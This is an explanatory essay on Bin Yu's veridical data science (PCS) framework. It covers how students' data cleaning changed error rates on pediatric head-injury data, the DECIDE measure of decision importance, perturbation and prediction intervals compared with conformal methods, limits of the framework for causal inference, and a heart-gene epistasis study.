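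In spring 2025, Yu gave this dataset to the 57 students in her graduate course. They all received the same instructions and had advice from a pediatric emergency doctor. Nineteen students later let the researchers use their cleaned versions. Some had kept less than 20% of the variables, and others had removed nearly a third of the children from the data.

Rewolinski and Yu then applied a single decision rule to all nineteen versions. The rule recommends a scan if a child shows signs of altered mental status or of a particular type of skull fracture, with the type depending on the child's age. All nineteen students had kept the variables it needs. A false negative is a child with a clinically important brain injury for whom the rule recommends no scan. The false negative rate ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%, although the rule and the original data were the same.

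These rates are probably shares of all the children. A rate of 0.05% among injured children alone would require nearly 2,000 of them, which is unlikely when so few scans find an injury. If the rates do cover all the children, the lowest and highest amount to about 20 and 160 missed injuries per 43,000 children.

To compare this spread with sampling uncertainty, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples from each student's version and applied the rule to those. The two kinds of variation were of the same order of magnitude, though the rates varied more across the nineteen students than across any one student's bootstrap samples, partly because a few students' rates were far from the rest. Bootstrap variation shrinks as a dataset grows, but disagreement about cleaning may not, so cleaning would probably matter less, relative to sampling, in a study of only 400 children.

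In a further test, the students' choice of variables could affect the results. Rewolinski and Yu fitted a logistic regression to 70% of each student's data and tested it on the other 30%. The rule was to scan when the predicted chance of an important injury exceeded 1 in 313, the estimated chance that a scan would cause a cancer. They measured the spread of the results by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half, which a few extreme values hardly affect. The spread was larger across students than across bootstrap samples for 14 of the 19 versions. This is better evidence than the first comparison, since outliers cannot explain it. However, they had to clean four of the versions further before fitting the regression, which added their own judgment calls.

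The design limits what one can conclude about data analysis in general. The participants were students on their first class project, and only a third of the class took part. They may have made some choices that an experienced colleague would reject, which would make the spread too wide. But they had all received the same teaching and advice, which may have made their choices more alike than those of unconnected analysts.

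A more serious problem is that each student's version served as its own test data. A student who dropped the children with confusing records also removed them from the error rate. Emergency doctors can't drop such children, so the test sets weren't representative, as Yu and Barter had said they should be. Scoring all nineteen versions on the same group of children would have separated the quality of the cleaning from the difficulty of the test.

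But professional analysts also disagree. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, cite a study by Aczel and colleagues in which independent analysts reanalyzed each of 100 published social science findings at least five times. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or the opposite one.

### Finding the choice that matters

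A wide spread shows that a result is fragile, but not which judgment call is responsible. Researchers who run every combination of choices often fit a regression that predicts the result from the choices, and treat its weights as measures of importance. Rewolinski and colleagues applied Yu's reality check to this practice. The regression explained about 82% of the variation in results for a published analysis of fertility and voting, but only 49% for one about whether people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names.

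Their alternative, called DECIDE, needs no such regression. It compares analyses that are identical except for one decision, measures how much their results differ, and averages this over all combinations of the other choices:

importance of decision i = average over b of [ variance over j of f(j, b) ]

Here f(j, b) is the result when the analyst picks option j for decision i and the combination b for everything else.

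The researchers illustrate it with three decisions, each with two options. The first two matter only in combination. For example, dropping incomplete records might raise accuracy by five percentage points with one algorithm and lower it by five with another. The third decision changes accuracy by four points regardless of the other two. DECIDE gives the first two an importance of 0.025², or 0.000625, and the third 0.02², or 0.0004. A regression without interaction terms gives the first two no importance, because their gains and losses cancel out. An analyst who relied on it would therefore examine the wrong decision.

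The method works best when someone has listed the options in advance and run nearly all the combinations. Researchers could not apply it directly to the nineteen students' datasets, which differ in many ways at once. The scores also depend on which options are listed, because adding an extreme option to a decision can make that decision look more important.

### Teaching the process

The textbook grew out of Yu's graduate course at Berkeley, according to the *People News* column in *Amstat News*, the American Statistical Association's magazine. In a message headed *Veridical Data Science*, Yu writes that the book took nine years and many versions because the framework kept changing. She and Barter wrote it for advanced undergraduates, beginning graduate students and experts in other fields.

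The book begins with the principles and the life cycle. It then covers cleaning, exploring and grouping data, and leaves prediction for the last part. This order makes cleaning prominent, which Yu and Barter say few textbooks do. Students practice on messy real data, in projects on organ donation around the world and on whether visitors to a shopping website will buy something. The book contains little mathematics, and nearly all of its code is in a separate online collection in R and Python. The exercises include both open-ended projects and questions with definite answers.

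Yu and Barter say they left the estimation of population parameters out of their book because their approach to inference was unfinished. They also say that ethics, fairness and privacy are outside the book's focus, though they consider these equally important. An analysis of hospital readmissions could therefore pass every PCS check and still treat some patients unfairly.

Yuval and Yoav Benjamini reviewed the book in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Yu calls their review "very positive", but her description of a review of her own book is weak evidence of how well the book works. The head injury project is more informative about the teaching because it shows how differently students clean the same data, even when given the same instructions.

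### Checks on generative AI

Rewolinski and Yu claim that the "one culture" of PCS gives data science and AI a common language for ensuring they are trustworthy and safe. Their case study supports the narrower claim that choices in data cleaning can change an error rate. For AI, they mainly offer advice on using chatbots and coding assistants. They believe this is the first formal guidance of its kind for the whole life cycle.

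They recommend three general checks: putting the same question to several AI systems, rewording the question to see whether the answer changes, and verifying the answer against trusted outside sources. The first two checks test stability, but only the third is a proper reality check, since different systems may have learned the same mistake from similar text.

Rewolinski and Yu also suggest using an AI system to write code that produces several cleaned versions of a dataset, or to create fake graphs for experts to compare with the real ones. They advise the analyst to have it build a model in small pieces and to review each one. They warn that these tools may not set a random seed, the starting number that lets others reproduce the results. They would never let an AI system draw conclusions from a graph.

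They expected the details to go out of date within a few years, and AI agents that carry out whole analyses have already made the advice to work in small pieces harder to follow. In October 2026, Rewolinski and colleagues warned that agents may introduce methodological decisions that analysts accept without full scrutiny. *VDSAgents* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds PCS checks into the agents themselves. It has separate agents for cleaning, preparing variables, modeling and evaluation, and each stage includes checks such as perturbations or tests of the code. The system outperformed two other automated systems on nine datasets. This suggests that an automated system can include PCS checks and still perform well, though an expert might not have accepted the agents' judgment calls.

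In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite patients' online medical questions as neutral clinical descriptions with the same medical content. Given the rewritten questions, several leading language models listed fewer possible diagnoses, and a larger share of them were plausible. But the lists also left out more of the most likely conditions and more of the dangerous ones that a doctor must not miss. The researchers did not call either wording better, since the choice depends on how much risk the user can accept. Rewording can therefore reveal that an answer is unstable without showing which version to trust. Language models also wrote the reference lists of diagnoses, and doctors checked only samples of the judging, so the scores partly measure agreement among models.

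Sanchez and Yu address a different problem, how to judge methods that explain what an AI model is doing. They grade such methods on five tiers:

1. The model predicts well, and the explanation describes it faithfully and is useful to a particular audience.
2. Independent experts can review the explanations efficiently.
3. The explanations are stable and mean the same thing to everyone involved.
4. The method works on many datasets and tasks.
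5. The explanations lead to new experiments or interventions that succeed.

Sanchez and Yu's main example is the iterative random forest, which they rate "robust" on tiers 1, 3 and 5 and "partial" on the other two. They count the fruit fly study toward the top tier, although that tier requires new results and the study compared the method's findings with past ones. The heart study fits better because later laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene pairs that the method had suggested. It is also stronger evidence that an accurate algorithm can identify causes, though five is a small number. Sanchez and Yu say that developing this method inspired the tiers, so its high ratings are not an independent test of the tiers.

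Yu and Barter end with initial thoughts on AI agents, including the idea that specialized critic agents could serve as experts in these reviews. This would save human time, which they now count under computability. It could also weaken the reality check, because a critic agent may share the errors of the system it reviews.

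## How PCS treats inference, and what it leaves out

Yu and Barter left the estimation of population parameters out of their textbook, but Yu and Kumbier had already proposed the perturbation interval, in *Veridical Data Science*, to express the uncertainty of such an estimate. It is the range of results across the perturbations the analyst chooses, counting only models that predict well enough. A bootstrap confidence interval is the special case in which the analyst uses one method and perturbs the data only by resampling.

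### From many estimates to one interval

Suppose researchers want to know how much higher pupils with a tutor score on an exam than similar pupils without one. Yu and Kumbier would have them take four steps:

1. Formulate the problem. The researchers turn the question into a quantity to estimate, here a difference in points. They choose the models, the perturbations and a measure of prediction error, and write down their reasons.
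2. Screen the models. They keep the set Λ* = {λ : ℓ(h^(λ), x, y) < τ}. Here λ stands for a model, h^(λ) for its prediction function, ℓ for its prediction error on the data x and y, and τ for the threshold.
3. Compute the target. For each surviving model λ and each version D of the data, they calculate the estimate T(D, λ).
4. Report the spread of these estimates.

With four models, two ways of cleaning the data and a threshold of 13, the results might look like this:

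| Model | Prediction error | Estimate, first cleaning | Estimate, second cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| B | 11 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| C | 12 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| D | 19 | Screened out | Screened out |

The perturbation interval runs from 1.8 to 3.0 points. With many more results, the researchers could report the 10th and 90th percentiles instead, as Yu and Kumbier suggest. The second cleaning gives a higher estimate under every model, so the researchers should find out how the two cleanings differ before they rely on either.

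A 95% confidence interval has a coverage guarantee. If its assumptions hold and many researchers repeat the study with new samples, about 95% of their intervals will contain the true difference. The range from 1.8 to 3.0 has no such guarantee. The three models and two ways of cleaning the data are not a random sample of all reasonable analyses, and if all six estimates share an error, the true difference may lie outside the range. The example also ignores sampling uncertainty, which the researchers could account for by drawing bootstrap samples from each cleaned dataset.

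Yu and Kumbier would answer that the guarantee is only as reliable as the probability model behind it. Without randomization, they regard that model as a "mental construct" that analysts must justify, and they think analysts seldom try. The error rate of a confidence interval is therefore known only under assumptions that may be false. Perturbation intervals have no known error rate, but they reveal disagreements between results from different models and cleaned versions of the data, which an analyst using only one of each would miss.

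The models also have to estimate the same thing. If model C adjusts for time spent on homework, and tutors make pupils do more homework, its estimate leaves out part of the benefit of tutoring. Yu and Kumbier limit their method to a single target and leave questions with several possible targets to future work.

### Testing against artificial data

Yu and Kumbier also distrust very small p-values. Researchers now commonly report values of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁸, but they rarely have enough data to know the shape of a distribution that far into its tail.

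In a PCS hypothesis test, the analyst generates data under the null hypothesis, runs the same analysis on the null data and the real data, and compares the two perturbation intervals. The null data can come from a probability model, a simulation of physical laws, or part of the real data that serves as a control group. Yu and Kumbier give an example from neuroscience, in which Elsayed and Cunningham tested whether a pattern across many neurons was only a by-product of simpler features, such as correlations over time. They generated artificial recordings that shared the simpler features but were otherwise random, and checked whether the pattern also appeared in them.

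Yu and Kumbier leave researchers to judge how far apart the two intervals must be, so the test has no set rate of false alarms, unlike a conventional test at the 5% level.

In their simulations, they tested a related method for choosing variables, not this comparison with null data. They built 630 variables from measurements on fly DNA and picked 25 at random to determine an artificial response. They fitted the lasso to 100 bootstrap samples at each of the ten settings that predicted best. Each variable's stability score was the share of these 1,000 fits that selected it. For comparison, they calculated p-values with two existing methods designed for use after variable selection.

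They did this in six settings. Some met the usual assumptions of a linear model and others broke them, for example by hiding 12 of the 25 relevant variables from the analyst. They compared the methods using ROC curves, which plot the share of relevant variables found against the share of irrelevant ones wrongly included. The stability scores compared favorably in all six settings, most clearly when there were fewer observations than variables or when the model was wrong.

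An ROC curve measures only how well a method ranks the variables. A score of 0.9 is not a 90% probability that a variable matters, and an analyst with real data still has to set a cutoff score. The simulations are good evidence for using the scores to choose which genes to test in a laboratory on a limited budget, but they don't show that the scores control the rate of false discoveries.

### Prediction intervals and coverage

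Prediction intervals are easier to check, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *PCS-UQ* (2025), Yu's group compared their intervals with those from conformal prediction, a family of methods that can put an interval around any algorithm's predictions. In the simplest version, the analyst fits the algorithm to half the data and measures its errors on the other half. If 90% of its errors on house prices are below $40,000, every interval extends $40,000 on either side of the prediction.

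These intervals will contain the prices of about 90% of new houses. If the algorithm is poor, the intervals will be wide, but the guarantee will still hold. It requires only that the old and new houses be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. But the 90% is an average over all houses. Since a small apartment and a mansion get intervals of the same width, the intervals may miss the price much more often for mansions.

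The PCS method adapts the width to each case. It picks the algorithm that predicts best on held-out data, refits it to 1,000 bootstrap samples and records the spread of the predictions for each house. Let m be the median prediction, and L and U the lower and upper ends of the spread. The interval then runs

from m − γ(m − L) to m + γ(U − m)

where the analyst sets the factor γ so that the intervals cover 90% of the known outcomes. With γ = 2, a spread of $20,000 on either side becomes $40,000, and one of $60,000 becomes $120,000. On Miami housing data, when the researchers added a constant instead of multiplying, the intervals missed the 90% target for houses larger than 2,850 square feet.

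Across 17 datasets with numerical outcomes, the PCS intervals covered between 90.2% and 92.0% of test cases, and the conformal intervals between 89.2% and 91.9%. The PCS intervals were on average 10–20% shorter than those of two conformal methods, but only 5% shorter than those of the best conformal method, which also uses bootstrap samples. On another six datasets the outcome was a category, and each method produced a set of plausible categories. The PCS sets were smaller than the conformal sets, by a median of 23% to 34% depending on the conformal method.

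In her message headed *Veridical Data Science*, Yu describes the result as an average reduction of 20% over the best conformal method on 23 datasets. This is about right for the six datasets with categories but far too high for the other 17. Even the 5% is hard to interpret, because the comparison helped the conformal methods in one way and limited them in another. The researchers chose each conformal method's algorithm by its test results, which helped those methods. But they used the same algorithm on every dataset, while the PCS method allowed a different one for each.

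The results for subgroups are more impressive. The PCS intervals consistently reached about 90% coverage in subgroups that the method was given no information about, whereas the best conformal method fell below that level in some of them. However, PCS was much slower. On three sets of images, it took between 100 and 500 minutes, while the conformal methods took two or three. Faster approximations took three to five minutes but lost part of the improvement.

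However, the study tests little of what distinguishes PCS from ordinary statistics. The researchers chose regression datasets without missing values to avoid uncertainty from cleaning, and they used only one algorithm per dataset because adding others usually made the intervals wider. The intervals therefore reflect mostly sampling uncertainty and the instability of a single algorithm. This fits poorly with Rewolinski and Yu's advice to keep several models that predict well. The narrower intervals from one algorithm are better if they still cover 90% of outcomes, but they no longer show how much good models disagree. The researchers also prove coverage only for a modified version of their method, which sets aside data to choose γ, and the proof relies on exchangeability, as conformal prediction does.

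An analyst also cannot calibrate an interval for a parameter in this way. The true effect of tutoring is never observed, so nobody can widen the range of 1.8 to 3.0 until it covers the truth 90% of the time. Yu's group met a similar obstacle with yes-or-no outcomes. One can observe whether it rained, for example, but not whether the chance of rain was really 50%.

### Who decides what is reasonable

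The tutoring interval depends heavily on the threshold. If the researchers lower the threshold from 13 to 11.5, they exclude model C and the interval shrinks to between 1.8 and 2.6. At 10.5, only model A remains, and the interval runs from 2.0 to 2.4. An analyst who wanted a precise-looking answer could find a reason for either of the lower thresholds.

Yu and Kumbier raise this objection themselves and agree that the choice of perturbations is subjective. They reply that choosing a probability model is subjective too, and that trust in either kind of result depends on how well the analyst has justified the choice. They say the analyst should publish the reasons so others can argue about which perturbations suit a field, much as scientists argue about the right controls for an experiment.

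This is a good reply to anyone who thinks confidence intervals are free of judgment. It is less help to someone who has to act on the result. A critic with the data and code can try another threshold, but most readers will only see the interval the analyst chose to report. Fixing the threshold before anyone sees the estimates would prevent the worst abuse. For predictions, the known outcomes also partly correct for the analyst's choices, because an analyst who chooses perturbations that are too mild will need a larger γ to reach 90%. Parameters have no such correction, so the objection is strongest for inference.

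### Effects that prediction can miss

Rewolinski and Yu acknowledge that work on PCS has so far "focused on predictions rather than inference". They note that inference typically relies on assumptions about distributions that people may be unable to check. They cite Dwivedi and colleagues, who used PCS to find subgroups in randomized trials, but list estimating treatment effects as a possible extension.

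The gap matters because an effect can be real and well measured even when individual outcomes are hard to predict. In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly give a drug to half of 20,000 patients, and 8% of the treated patients die, compared with 10% of the untreated. The drug lowers the death rate by two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 2.8. But the best prediction for every patient is still survival, and it is wrong for 9% of them whether or not the analyst knows who took the drug.

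A model that includes the drug makes no fewer wrong guesses than a trivial one. Breiman had told Efron that causal factors from such a model deserve little trust, but here they deserve a great deal because the trial was randomized. Yu and Kumbier's framework allows an analyst to keep the predictability principle by predicting a different target, such as the difference in death rates in a second trial, but someone then has to run that trial.

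Without randomization, the difficulty is worse. Suppose ambitious parents are more likely to hire a tutor and to help with homework. If the data contain nothing about parents, all six estimates of the tutoring effect may be too high, and they may agree closely. In *Challenges in Statistics*, Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) explain that even a very large sample may not solve such problems. The analyst needs causal assumptions, for example that no important common cause is missing, and has to defend them with knowledge of the subject because the analyst cannot test them with the data.

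Critics made related points about Breiman that also apply to PCS. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2020) describes a "ladder of causation" whose rungs are questions about association, about intervention and about what would have happened otherwise. Answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one. For example, the exam scores of pupils who happen to have tutors are information about association, written p(y | x). That information alone can't answer the intervention question of how pupils would score if a school gave everyone a tutor, written p(y | do(x)).

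The statistician Ying Nian Wu suggested to Pearl that causal models also predict, but for data from a different distribution. This resembles Yu and Barter's rule for choosing a test set. Yu and Kumbier likewise think the goal of most applied problems can be seen as prediction at some level. Pearl objected that putting all models into one category hides what kind of information each question requires. He seems right, since Breiman's test sets fell short for lack of information about interventions. Pearl is still happy to leave the prediction to a black-box algorithm once a causal model has determined what to estimate and how to reduce bias.

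Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"*, give a simpler case. If Y causes X, X can predict Y without having any effect on it. Fever, for example, helps to predict an infection, but bringing down the fever does not remove the infection. An analyst could confirm the prediction in new hospitals, with other algorithms and with the data cleaned in other ways, and fever would still not be a cause of the infection. Bonvini and colleagues suspect that people commonly misread importance scores as causal, just as they misread regression weights.

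They also show where good prediction does help. To estimate the effect of tutoring, an analyst can fit one model for who gets a tutor and another for exam scores, and use their errors to correct the estimated effect. If the models include every common cause of tutoring and scores, the remaining bias is at most a constant times the product of the two models' errors. If both errors are 0.1, their product is 0.01, so flexible algorithms can greatly improve causal estimates.

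Even so, the settings that predict best are not always best for estimating the effect. Some estimators work better if the models follow the data more closely than is ideal for prediction. This makes individual predictions noisier but reduces their systematic error, and much of the noise cancels out when the predictions are averaged. A PCS screen could discard those settings. Bonvini and colleagues add that using the data to determine how closely the models should follow it is largely an open problem, so there is no ready replacement for the screen.

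Baiocchi and Rodu's three types of reasoning help show what PCS leaves out. PCS prediction intervals use outcome reasoning, since the analyst can compare them with outcomes. A PCS test that generates null data from a probability model relies partly on model reasoning. The conclusion of the drug trial depends on warranted reasoning, and perturbation afterwards cannot replace the randomization.

PCS could do more for causal questions than it has so far. Yu and Kumbier point out that causal researchers already test how an estimate would change if there were an unmeasured common cause. PCS could treat this as another perturbation. If parents' ambition might account for up to 1.5 points of the tutoring difference, the interval would widen from 1.8–3.0 to 0.3–3.0. The data can't determine the 1.5, but a reader could at least see how much the interval depends on it.

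### From predictions to experiments

Yu and Kumbier do not claim that PCS establishes causes. They write that causality implies predictability and stability across many experimental conditions, but that these do not imply causality and cannot replace a physical experiment. They propose using PCS as a recommendation system that ranks hypotheses so that scientists test the most promising ones first.

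The heart disease study shows how this works. In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) looked for epistasis, in which the joint effect of several genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. They used heart scans and genetic data from 29,661 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. They first narrowed 15 million genetic variants to 1,405 with standard regressions, which test one variant at a time. Then they trained a version of the iterative random forest to distinguish people with high heart muscle mass from people with low heart muscle mass, leaving out those in the middle.

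The forest was right only 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but it was the best of the algorithms they tried, so it passed their prediction check. They grouped the variants by location, and the method identified three candidate interactions, all involving a little-studied gene called CCDC141.

The Stanford cardiologist Euan Ashley, who led the work with Yu, says in Kay (2026), *Behind the Science*, that the only way to show causality is to "go into cells and actually manipulate those genes". To test for causes, his laboratory used short pieces of RNA to silence three of the genes, separately and in two pairs, in heart muscle cells grown from stem cells. Some of the cells carried a mutation that causes hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. A camera photographed the cells as they flowed through a narrow channel, and software measured their size.

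| Silenced | Reduction in median size, healthy cells | Reduction in median size, diseased cells |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC141 | No effect | 3.2% |
| IGF1R | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| Both | 9.3% | 8.5% |

In healthy cells, silencing CCDC141 had an effect only when IGF1R was also silenced, which is the pattern expected under epistasis. In diseased cells, the joint reduction exactly equals the sum of the two separate ones. Wang and colleagues report that their statistical test rejected a simple additive effect in both cell types, but these percentages are convincing evidence of an interaction only in the healthy cells.

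Yu counts four of the study's five recommendations as confirmed. This is a success for a model with 55% accuracy, and it counts against the view, which Yu and Barter share with Breiman, that a model that predicts badly is unlikely to have captured any truth. A strict accuracy threshold would have ended the project before any laboratory work. The researchers instead made a judgment call to assess the forest by whether it did better than rival models on a problem where every signal is weak, and the experiments suggest they were right to do so.

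The findings are limited because all the people in the analysis were White British, and the researchers had no second database with both heart scans and genetic data in which to repeat it. Silencing a gene in a dish also differs from carrying a common variant of it for life. Some of the recommendations were more likely to be right than others. Earlier studies had already linked CCDC141 and another of the three genes, TTN, to heart muscle mass, whereas no variant that the researchers mapped to IGF1R had reached significance in their standard regressions. Yu and Kumbier hope that PCS leads to experiments "that have higher yields than otherwise". To measure the improvement, researchers would also have to silence genes that the method ranked low and see how many change the cells.
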